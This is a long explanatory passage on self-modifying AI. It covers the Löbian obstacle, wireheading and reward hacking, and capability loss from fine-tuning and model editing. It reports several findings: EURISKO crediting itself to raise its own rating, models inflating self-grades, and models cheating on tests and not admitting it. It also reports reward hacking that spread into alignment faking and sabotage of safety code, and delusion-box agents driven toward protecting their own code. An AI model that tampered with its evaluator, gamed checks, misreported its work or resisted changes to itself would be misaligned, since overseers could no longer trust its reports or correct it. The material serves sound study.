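Finally, the machine protects only what its utility function values. It may replace that function if it can prove that the new one is better by the standard of the old one. It may also make itself stupid. In Schmidhuber's example, an environment rewards the machine for repeating one simple action as fast as possible, and it might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. It would have proved that the deletion served its utility function, but if its designers had wanted it to do anything else, they would consider it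 self-destruction.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

An agent that could predict every move its successor would make would already be as capable as the successor. An agent building a more capable successor therefore has to approve it without knowing exactly what it will do. Researchers call this problem Vingean reflection, after Vinge. People manage this in simple cases. *Vingean reflection*, an explanatory article by Yudkowsky, uses the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched for them, so they had good reason to believe it would try to win and do so effectively.

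The Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied whether an agent that relies on proof could conclude that its successor's actions will be safe. Suppose an agent acts only after proving, from a set of axioms called T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The agent would naturally argue that the successor will act only after proving an action safe, so its actions will be safe. In a 2013 paper on self-modifying AI, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that the agent can't complete this argument. They called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

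The argument needs the principle that whatever T proves is true. To apply it to a statement P, the agent must be able to prove "if T proves P, then P" in T. Löb's theorem (1955) shows that T can prove this only if it can also prove P. The agent could therefore trust its successor's proof that an action is safe only if it could already prove the same thing in T without the successor. It can't get a guarantee in advance that covers every action the successor might take.

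The short proof of Löb's theorem uses three rules, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions. First, if T proves A, then T proves □A, the statement that T proves A. Second, T proves that if it proves both "A implies B" and A, then it proves B. Third, T proves that □A implies □□A. The proof also needs a self-referential sentence L, equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Now suppose that T proves □P → P.

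1. T can prove that if □L holds, then □(□L → P) holds too, because L is equivalent to □L → P.
2. T can also prove that □L implies □□L. Combining this with step 1 shows that □L implies □P.
3. By assumption □P implies P, so □L implies P.
4. But "□L implies P" is what L says. T has therefore proved L, and so it also proves □L.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give P.

A system that accepted □P → P for every statement P would prove every statement, including false ones such as 0 = 1, so its proofs would be worthless as a guide to safety. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, states that agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent.

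The Gödel machine faces the same obstacle, except when a rewrite obviously leaves the results of its reasoning unchanged, as when a subroutine gives the same answers faster. If the new code will go on to rewrite itself whenever it finds a proof, the machine must show that those later rewrites will be good without knowing what they are. Schmidhuber requires the first proof to cover all later changes, which prevents a bad switch but may also leave the machine unable to justify many good ones.

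One partial solution is to give the successor weaker axioms. An agent can add to T an axiom stating that whatever T proves is true. This causes no contradiction, because the axiom covers only proofs in the original T, not proofs in the enlarged system. The agent can then trust a successor that uses T alone. With a hundred such axioms, each stating that whatever the system below it proves is true, the agent could begin a line of a hundred successors. But each generation could trust fewer later generations than the one before, and the last could trust none. The successors could still become faster and better at everything else.

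*A simple model of the Loebstacle* shows what goes wrong when the axioms don't weaken. Each agent in a sequence can continue, quit or explode, and sensible agents ought to continue indefinitely. But if they all use the same formal system, they can fail to trust the next agent because of limits on what they can prove about one another, even when none of them is malicious or incompetent.

Another approach is to let the successor think but not act. The mathematician Nik Weaver explains in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that an agent which hands over control must endorse every judgement the successor might make. If the successor only gives advice, the agent has to endorse one judgement at a time, which Weaver shows how to do. If the advice comes with a complete proof, the agent can check each line and need not trust the successor at all.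 Limiting the successor to advice is safer but much slower, because the fast successor has to wait for the slower agent before anything happens.

An agent could also give up certainty. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues described a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Its estimates can't be exact, but they can be accurate to within any margin larger than zero. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a partial way around the obstacle, and proposes that an agent should trust its successor only approximately and for a limited period. The paper concludes that such limits constrain recursive self-improvement without ruling it out. On this account, a self-improving system most needs an accurate model of how it processes information, makes mistakes and responds to changes in itself.

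*Löb-Safe Logics* changes the logic instead. It shows that several standard theories of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and it offers two replacements that stay consistent. Any replacement has to give up something that the contradiction relies on, and what remains may be too weak for an agent to approve a successor. *Embedded Agency* notes that the results available in 2019 covered only limited kinds of decision-maker, such as agents that accept any outcome above a fixed threshold. An agent that always seeks the best outcome has to show that a successor is good enough and also compare it with the alternatives.

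Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, describe the aim of this research as enabling an agent to reason reliably about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent than it is. The obstacle concerns one very strong kind of reliability, a proof that everything the successor proves will be true. Developers have never had such a proof for an AI and release new models anyway, so the obstacle doesn't stop an AI from changing itself. It matters in practice because an AI that wanted to be completely certain of keeping its goals might never be able to change much, and one that changes faster must rely on weaker evidence.

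### Proofs about code and proofs about models

An agent can still prove many useful things about a change without proving that all its successor's reasoning is sound. It might prove that a new version of a program never writes outside its own folder, or always gives the same answers as the old version. This is called formal verification. A computer checks a mathematical proof that the program has some property on every input the proof covers, whereas a test checks only the inputs somebody chose to try.

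Verifying a program means proving something about it, for example that it can't crash with a memory error, whatever input it receives. This used to take too much work to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts 20 person-years. Language models can now help write such proofs, which is reducing the effort required.

An old idea becomes more practical when proofs are easy to produce. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes requiring a self-modifying program to supply a proof with every modification. People could then establish properties of the whole system even though its code keeps changing. The evaluator is a proof checker, which can be small and simple even when the proofs are complicated. The part of the system that proposes changes could be unreliable or even hostile, because the checker would reject any change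 whose proof was faulty.

The checker has to stay fixed, or any new checker must come with a proof that the old one accepts. Pu and colleagues point out that changing the mechanism of improvement can invalidate earlier verification. For example, a proof that an agent's harness always checks security certificates does not cover the harness after its next edit. The agent would have to prove the property again for every version, or prove that each edit preserves it.

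Even perfect checking wouldn't establish that one model is better than another. "Better" has no agreed mathematical definition when it means helping customers, doing research or keeping the goals the designers intended. Unlike a subroutine for sorting a list, a language model's weights don't come with a description of what they do, so there is often no precise property to prove. A proof about a model's effects would also need axioms about the people who use it and the world it acts in.

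Some narrower statements are easy to establish. A laboratory can run two models and show that the new one answers 450 of 500 fixed questions correctly, compared with 430 for the old one. Schmidhuber allowed for this in his design, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does. But to conclude that the new model will be more useful, the machine would need another axiom connecting scores on those questions to success elsewhere, and that axiom might be false. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that the benchmark scores of coding agents that edit their own code were a poor guide to the agents' potential for further self-improvement.

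Today's self-modifying programs therefore rely mainly on tests. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but evaluates its changes by benchmark scores instead of proofs. This lets it adopt improvements it could never prove, but it can also adopt changes that raise the score without improving anything else.

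## Raising the score instead of the ability

A system that can edit itself can raise its score most directly by editing whatever produces the score. Minsky described the human version in *The Society of Mind* (1986), in a section titled "Self-knowledge is dangerous". He thought that if people could control their own pleasure systems, they could have the pleasure of success without accomplishing anything, and that this would be the end of everything.

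In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner ran wires into the reward centres of rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. The rats preferred the lever to food (Hibbard, 2015, *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*). Wireheading takes its name from these experiments.

### EURISKO

EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built at Stanford University, was one of the first programs to cheat its own evaluator. It looked for new ideas in fields such as mathematics, chip design and a fleet war game. It also looked for new heuristics, rules of thumb that would help it make further discoveries, so it was an early attempt at recursive self-improvement.

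EURISKO kept a record for each concept and rule, including a number called its Worth. The journalist George Johnson describes how the Worth of the energy gun, a weapon in the war game, fell from 500 to 100 after armour easily stopped it in simulated battles. The record also listed the concept's creator. At first this was always Lenat, but as the program ran, more and more records listed a rule instead.

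In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat reports that one of the first rules the program wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, nearly the maximum. He and his colleagues couldn't see why it was rated so highly until they found that whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent, because the rules could edit all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. In the end he put a small amount of code where the rest of the program couldn't change it.

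The second bug appeared during what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", when EURISKO produced a rule that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be eliminated. The rule was itself machine-made and happened to be one of the first that EURISKO deleted, which ended the purge. Some retellings say it was the very first, but Lenat doesn't. He does say it was lucky. If EURISKO had deleted its rules in a different order, it could have lost most of what it had learned about how to make discoveries.

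EURISKO caught some of its bad changes without relying on luck. Each rule had a quick test of whether it might be relevant to a task and a fuller test of whether it really was. The program once loosened the quick test of a successful rule, H12, by replacing "and" with "or". The new version passed the quick test much more often, but it passed the fuller test no more often than before. EURISKO detected this, deleted the new version and wrote rules against making similar changes. This check worked because the change affected only one of the two tests, whereas H59 could change the record that determined its own rating.

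Lenat also evaluated the program's work himself. Every morning he went through the night's results, removed rules he thought were wrong and rewarded ones he liked. When EURISKO's fleet won a national tournament of the war game in 1981, he gave himself about 60% of the credit. He had hoped that the program would also improve the code that controlled it, but its attempts always produced bugs. It also tried to speed itself up by replacing functions with faster ones that gave the same answer only in some cases. Most of these replacements were bugs too, though a few were improvements.

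The winning fleet relied on loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means that a system satisfies the stated objective in a way its designers didn't intend. It differs from wireheading because EURISKO really did win the battles. Lenat didn't mind, since he wanted to win the tournament, but he noted that the designs offered few lessons for a real navy.

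### The reward, the senses and the evaluator

A wireheading system can interfere at several points between the world and its score. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, use the example of a cleaning robot that gets more reward the less dirt it sees. It could cheat in three main ways:

- It could tamper with the reward by finding the place in its memory where the reward is stored and writing in the highest possible number.
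- It could tamper with its senses by closing its eyes, or by replacing the picture from its camera with one of a clean room.
- It could tamper with the evaluator by rewriting the function that turns pictures into rewards, so that every room counts as spotless.

Which of these is worth doing depends on how the robot's reward is calculated. If the reward came directly from the true state of the room, the robot would gain nothing from a false picture of it. But a real machine has to work out its reward from its observations, so it can gain by falsifying them. One remedy is to reward the robot for what it believes about the room. Closing its eyes then doesn't help, because it still believes the dirt is there. But Majha and colleagues point out that beliefs are stored in memory, and the robot might edit those instead.

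Researchers tested four kinds of tampering in a simulation. An agent moved around a grid looking for a place that dispensed rewards, and one blue square would alter its reward, its senses or the functions behind them. Agents that planned only a few moves ahead sometimes missed the blue square, but those that planned far enough ahead consistently went to it. They had been programmed to maximise reward, so the experiment mainly shows that a better planner is more likely to find the shortcut. It doesn't show that every kind of AI would take it.

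When people are the evaluator, a system could raise its reward by manipulating or threatening them. Hibbard calls this corrupting the reward generator and treats it separately from self-delusion, in which the system deceives only itself. He proposes that the system predict how people would judge the same events before and after its action. Suppose people would rate a future at 0.5 out of 1 now, but at 0.9 after the system had influenced them. The strictest version of his rule gives the action a value of zero because it raised their rating. The rule depends on an accurate model of human values and of what changes them, and Hibbard thinks its safety could probably be estimated but not proved. It could also stop a system from teaching people to appreciate something worthwhile.

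### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which goals would lead an ideal agent to deceive itself. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, which the agent can program to change those observations in any way. At first the box changes nothing. The agent has unlimited computing power and has learned enough about its surroundings to suspect that the box exists.

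| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Total reward | Sets its reward to 1, the maximum, at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal quickly, as judged by its observations | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of what it will observe next | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
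| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Does not use it consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent will use the box once it is sure enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it exists and r̄ the average reward the agent expects without using it. Trying the box is worth at least P, because the reward is 1 if the box works. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), assuming the agent would earn the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is 83% if the agent expects to earn 0.8 without the box, but 56% if it expects only 0.2, so an agent that is doing badly needs less evidence before it cheats.

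A goal-seeking agent may need very little evidence that the box will work before using it. Its utility halves with every step it takes to reach the goal. If the honest route takes ten steps and the agent can use the box to fake success in two, it will do so once P, its estimated probability that the box will work, exceeds 1 in 256.

The knowledge-seeking agent resists the box because the box can show it only the output of a program the agent wrote itself, and it learns more from the world outside. Ring and Orseau conclude that this kind of agent may be the best basis for a general AI. But it would serve people only if their sole goal were also to learn as much as possible. It might be willing to do dangerous experiments, and it would have no reason to clean a room once it knew everything about the dirt.

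Ring and Orseau note that requiring proof, as a Gödel machine does, would not stop the agent from using the box either. The machine could correctly prove that false observations increase its utility if its utility function counts observed reward.

### What happens when the agent's code can change

In the first version of the model, the agent loses nothing by deceiving itself because nothing can harm it. Ring and Orseau then store the agent's code in the world, where the agent or its surroundings can alter it. They compare each agent with a "survival agent", whose only goal is to keep its original code.

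"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" argues that, in a simple case, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like the survival agent. In this case, any change to the agent's code would turn it into a simpleton that always takes the same action and receives zero reward. As long as its code stays the same, the agent can give itself a reward of 1 at every step, so it only has to protect its code. It can still see the world while it does this, because it needs to falsify only the reward, not its other observations.

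The other two self-deceiving agents have a harder choice, because they have to replace what they see to score well, but then they can't see threats to their code. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and then use the box. A prediction-seeking agent has to look at the world to protect itself, but looking exposes it to surprises, which count as mistakes. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because it can't learn much as a simpleton, but survival alone doesn't satisfy it.

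A system that loses its original purpose can therefore end up with a strong motive to preserve itself. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" because not all of them are proved, and the equivalence with the survival agent holds only under their special conditions. Their agents also maximise a stated quantity by definition, whereas real AI systems acquire their aims through training.

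### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested something close to a delusion box on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models did three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news story in one sentence. They trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

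- In the control condition, the reward was an external score for the answer.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

Comparing the last two conditions separates the effect of controlling the reward from the effect of being asked for a grade. Africa and Ting first showed mathematically that if a model can always give itself full marks and honest work earns less, giving itself full marks is the best strategy. If honest work earns at most 0.7 out of 1, for example, the model loses at least 0.3 in each honest round.

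The training results matched this. On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as average grade minus average accuracy. When the grade controlled the reward, inflation reached about 0.92 on summaries but about 0.20 on film reviews, perhaps because it is less clear what makes a good summary.

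Separating the grade from the reward reduced inflation on summaries to about 0.55. On the other two tasks, inflation was close to zero or negative. The remaining 0.55 may exaggerate the models' overconfidence, because the external score measured how much a summary's wording overlapped with that of a reference summary, and a good summary in different words would score poorly. A model that thought its summary deserved 0.7 might have judged its quality reasonably but underestimated how strict the scoring was. The difference between the conditions, about 0.37, is better evidence of how much inflation comes from control over the reward.

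Mistral still answered about 75% of the arithmetic questions correctly while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat honest work and inflated grades as two sources of reward that add together. But in the selfgrade condition correct answers earned no extra reward, so a simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do single-digit arithmetic and training didn't push it to stop.

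They propose keeping the grade out of the reward. This is easy when the experimenters control the training program, but a system that could edit its own training program could put the grade back into the reward. They also warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even without a direct reward, for example to influence whether its developers release it.

### Cheating that spreads

Developers of large models rarely let a model choose its own reward, but they often reward it for passing an automatic check. A model can sometimes pass the check without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, a term that covers both wireheading and specification gaming.

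Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the side effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious people and sabotaging code meant for safety research. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on some tasks where it acted as an agent.

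When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but this mostly didn't lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. The damage therefore seems to depend partly on how the model interprets cheating. The researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks that allowed it, so the experiment shows that cheating can lead to other misbehaviour, but not how often it does in normal training.

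When a system improves itself, a false gain is worse than no gain. A change that teaches the system to fool one test could also make it more likely to misreport its next change or to keep people from finding the problem.

### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker in December that includes a test of reward hacking. The company also does private evaluations for AI developers, but it says it pays for the public ones itself and controls what it publishes. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

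Even the lowest of these rates could matter for a system that makes many changes. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan argues the rate should be very close to zero because agents meet such opportunities many times a day. If each opportunity carried an independent 0.8% risk, an agent would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred opportunities. At 4.1%, the chance would be over 98%. Real opportunities are not independent and may be less tempting than the test scenarios, so these figures only illustrate how the risk accumulates.

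The rates also depend heavily on the test. On the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate of any model tested, at 11%, and the next lowest was 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control cheating. This suggests some cheating comes from unclear rules, though an agent that sets its own tasks might have nobody to give it such instructions.

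Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic computer security tasks with clear rules. All five tried to get around the rules, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs depending on the model, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found that when questioned afterwards, the models didn't always admit what they had done, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. But a self-improving system that relied on its own account of whether a change was legitimate would again be grading itself.

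### Whether trained systems want reward

Ring and Orseau's argument applies to agents that want reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning usually won't produce such agents. Reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, and that thinking doesn't have to be about reward.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. The training strengthens habits such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot becomes intelligent enough to understand what the button does. Turner questions whether it would then want to press it. Its training has made it care about rubbish, and it can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead. It therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, much as Omohundro's book-loving agent has a reason not to become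 an arsonist.

Some people reply that training selects for high reward, so it must produce agents that seek reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for leaving many descendants, yet people mostly pursue other things. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably goes with it, such as tidy floors. He accepts that some agents could come to value reward, that people seem to value it to some degree, and that an idealised agent defined as a reward maximiser would wirehead. He also said he had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from a language model, whose training text already includes a great deal about reward.

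Other writers disagree about how widely his argument applies. The essayist Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms, according to the post *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a request for proofs or experiments that would settle the question.

Africa and Ting's experiment is a useful test of Turner's argument because they trained their models with REINFORCE, one of the algorithms he says it covers. The models learned to give themselves high grades, but they didn't need to want reward to do so. Some grades were higher by chance, those grades received more reward, and training made them more common. Turner considers a similar case, in which an AI happens to press the button early in training, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI understands what the button does. In the selfgrade condition, the model had to grade itself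 every round, which amounted to pressing the button.

Africa and Ting did not try changing the rule after training, which would be one way to tell a habit from a desire. They could have told the model that low grades now earn the reward and observed what it did before any further training. A model that wanted reward would switch to low grades at once, while one with only a habit would keep giving high grades.

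The evidence from larger models also fits Turner's view better than it fits the delusion box. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained a model on tasks that invited increasingly serious cheating, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It altered that code in far less than 1% of about 33,000 trials. The models that Gray Swan and AISI tested were not being trained at the time, so cheating could not earn them reward. They may have been repeating habits from training, or trying to look successful for some other reason. MacDiarmid's model went on to commit sabotage, which is hard to explain as a simple desire for higher reward.

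This is only partly reassuring, because a system can corrupt its evaluator without wanting reward. H59 had no desires. EURISKO favoured rules with a high Worth, and H59 happened to raise its own. Turner's argument protects a self-modifying agent that judges each change by what it already cares about and can foresee the effects. It offers much less protection if an automatic process tries many changes and keeps whichever scores best. Turner's robot might decide to leave the button alone, but a program that tested a thousand versions of the robot and selected for the most reward would keep the version that pressed it.

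## Why easy enhancements of a well-tuned mind have costs

A change can raise a system's score without any cheating and still damage an ability that nobody measured. People who want to improve the human brain face the same problem, and they argue that if a simple change made brains much better without doing any harm, evolution would probably have found it already.

### Algernon's Law and its exceptions

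*Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) states that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The law is named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically raised intelligence does not last. Yudkowsky reasoned that the brain is at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves. Mutations produce small changes, and natural selection keeps those that help people survive and reproduce. If one mutation could greatly raise intelligence without serious side effects, most people would already have it. He expected the typical side effect to be specialisation, in which one ability takes neurons from others.

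The rule allows for enhancements that are complicated, small, or disadvantageous only in evolutionary terms. Yudkowsky suggested that engineers could combine several changes that would each be harmful alone, which would take evolution a very long time. He called the rule a tool for planning and wrote that it "can be outwitted, but it can't be outwitted by accident". A system that adopts shortcuts is relying on getting around the rule by accident.

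Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned the rule into a question to ask about any proposed enhancement: why have we not already evolved to be that way? They accept three kinds of answer:

- Trade-offs have changed. Evolution fitted people to a life of hunting and gathering, and a feature that cost too much then may be affordable now.
- Our values differ from evolution's standard, which is reproduction. Contraception is useful to people although natural selection would never favour it.
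- Evolution has limits. People have tools and materials that evolution lacked. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution with this answer, because evolution has often managed with primitive means what engineers still can't do.

Brain size is a good test of the argument. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) reports that it correlates with cognitive ability in people at about 0.4, so it accounts for roughly 16% of the variation. As the argument predicts, larger brains also had drawbacks that could have kept them from evolving. The brain is 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. A larger head also made birth more dangerous. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have reduced these drawbacks, so a moderately larger brain might now be worth having. However, this is an explanation after the fact, and anyone who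 looks hard enough can find some drawback to almost any trait.

Drugs are harder to judge. Bostrom and colleagues advise caution about modafinil, which keeps people awake. Well-fed people could safely sleep less if sleep only saved energy, but it has other functions that scientists poorly understand. There is a better evolutionary reason to expect methylphenidate (Ritalin) to help, since hunter-gatherers had to watch for predators and had little need to concentrate on a page of text. Even so, a good evolutionary argument doesn't replace a trial. Bowman and colleagues (2023) found that "smart" drugs made people put more effort into mental work but lowered the quality of that effort.

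In *The Algernon Argument* (2010), the essayist Gwern applies the same reasoning to supplements and doubts that most of them work, though he makes an exception for stimulants. He cites a study of a mutation in the gene RIMS1 that is associated with both enhanced cognition and an eye disease. This fits the rule, but it is only one case.

### When the argument applies to machines

The argument applies to any system, with or without neurons, that a powerful search has already tuned for the purpose we care about, provided the search could have tried the proposed change.

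Training a language model is a search of this kind. It adjusts billions of weights, a little at a time, to reduce the model's average error over a vast range of text. A toy model with a single weight, w, shows what can happen when someone adjusts a trained model for one task. Suppose the error is (w − 1)² on the first task and (w + 1)² on the second. Training on both settles on w = 0, where each error is 1. Moving w to 1 reduces the first error to 0 but raises the second to 4, so the average error doubles. Moving w only halfway, to 0.5, raises the average error by a quarter as much. A real model has so many weights that some changes may help one task without hurting another, but a change chosen only for its effect on the first task may not be one of them.

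The three exceptions also apply to machines. A hospital may not mind if its medical model loses the ability to write poetry. Cheaper chips can make a larger model affordable. Training changes only the weights, not the harness or the training algorithm. We should therefore expect hidden drawbacks mainly from changes to weights that training has already tuned.

### Forgetting after narrow retraining

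Developers often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Eight specialised in mathematics, eight in programming and three in estimating the nutrients in a meal. The mathematics models' average accuracy on competition problems rose from 11% to 56%. But across all three specialities, scores for general abilities such as following instructions fell by 33 percentage points on average.

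The nutrition models, which had trained on descriptions of meals in English, lost the most:

| Average of three nutrition models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Error in nutrient estimates | 35.3 | 16.4 |
| Recognises that a message is not about food | 98.8% | 22.6% |
| Replies in the user's language | 77.3% | 1.9% |

A fine-tuned model would even answer "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate figure. Excluding the nutrition models, the average loss of general ability is still large, at about 24 points. Some tests also check the format of the answer, so a model may have kept an ability but stopped answering in the required format.

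Tang and colleagues recovered most of the loss without further training. They had the fine-tuned model answer first, then gave its answer to the original model, which wrote the final reply. This kept 92% of the specialised gains and restored 94% of the lost general performance. One system can therefore have both sets of abilities, but it has to run two models for every question. The method also needs the original model, so it wouldn't help a system that had overwritten its only copy.

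Standard tests may not reveal the damage. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training on legal text raised an 80-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a common knowledge test, by 0.4% and its score for following instructions by 0.7%, but lowered its performance across different languages by 16.4%. An evaluator that used only the first two tests would have accepted the change as a slight improvement.

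How much a model forgets depends on how it learns. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught a small language model new tasks in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated answers the researchers supplied, and in reinforcement learning, it produced its own answers and got a reward for correct ones. Both methods could reach the same performance on the new task, but supervised fine-tuning weakened older abilities, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

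The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from those of the original. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)]

Here p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the original model and the new model, respectively, give answer y. Suppose a question has two correct answers and the original model gives each half the time. If the model learns to imitate examples that use the first answer 90% of the time, the KL divergence rises from 0 to about 0.51, but the model is not correct any more often. Reinforcement learning does not push the model toward that change, because both answers earn the same reward.

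The KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small test network and 71% in the language models. Supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when Shenfeld and colleagues gave the test network correct answers chosen to keep it as close as possible to the original. This suggests that unnecessary changes cause most of the damage.

Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted the questions that models answered correctly before further training and wrongly afterwards, and those that went from wrong to right. Training that turned raw language models into assistants or reasoners brought moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic, with low to moderate forgetting overall. Algernon's Law is therefore too strong as a strict rule about trained networks. Careless retraining often badly damages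 a model's existing abilities, but the damage can be small when retraining is done carefully.

### Editing facts one at a time

Researchers can also change a fact that a model has learned, such as who leads a country, by calculating which weights to alter and altering them directly. This takes much less work than retraining. One edit usually does little visible harm, but *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that a model edited many times in sequence with a method called MEMIT slowly lost other facts and abilities, then abruptly broke down after about 1,400 edits. GPT-2 XL, an older language model, lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before that point.

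Later work partly explains why repeated edits damage a model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, found that a model's general abilities depend heavily on a few dominant patterns in its weights, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. Protecting these patterns preserved much of the model's general ability through up to 20,000 edits. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that the methods that still work after many edits all rescale each update using statistics from earlier ones. With this rescaling, early edits can help later ones.

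The problem remains for some widely studied methods. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that MEMIT and a newer method, AlphaEdit, fail after 2,000 sequential edits, while editing facts together in a batch still works after 10,000. So the number of edits can't be the whole cause. A batch method can account for all the edits at once, like Yudkowsky's packages of changes that compensate for one another. A self-modifying system that fixed each problem as it arose would lose this advantage.

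### Training on insecure code

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes forgetting, which reduces what a model can do, from losing a safety property, such as reliably refusing dangerous requests. The same update can make a model more capable and less safe.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then sometimes gave answers to unrelated questions that expressed a willingness to kill people or a desire to take over the world, which they called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions chosen afterwards because they gave interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds that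 the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. Learning to write flawed code was not enough to cause the effect, and the apparent purpose of the code mattered.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They trained one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code, and had both complete 240 neutral sentences. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code described ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

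Only two of the 12 models showed the effect consistently when the researchers repeated the training, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The effect usually appeared after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven training runs where it occurred, stopping the training early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill.

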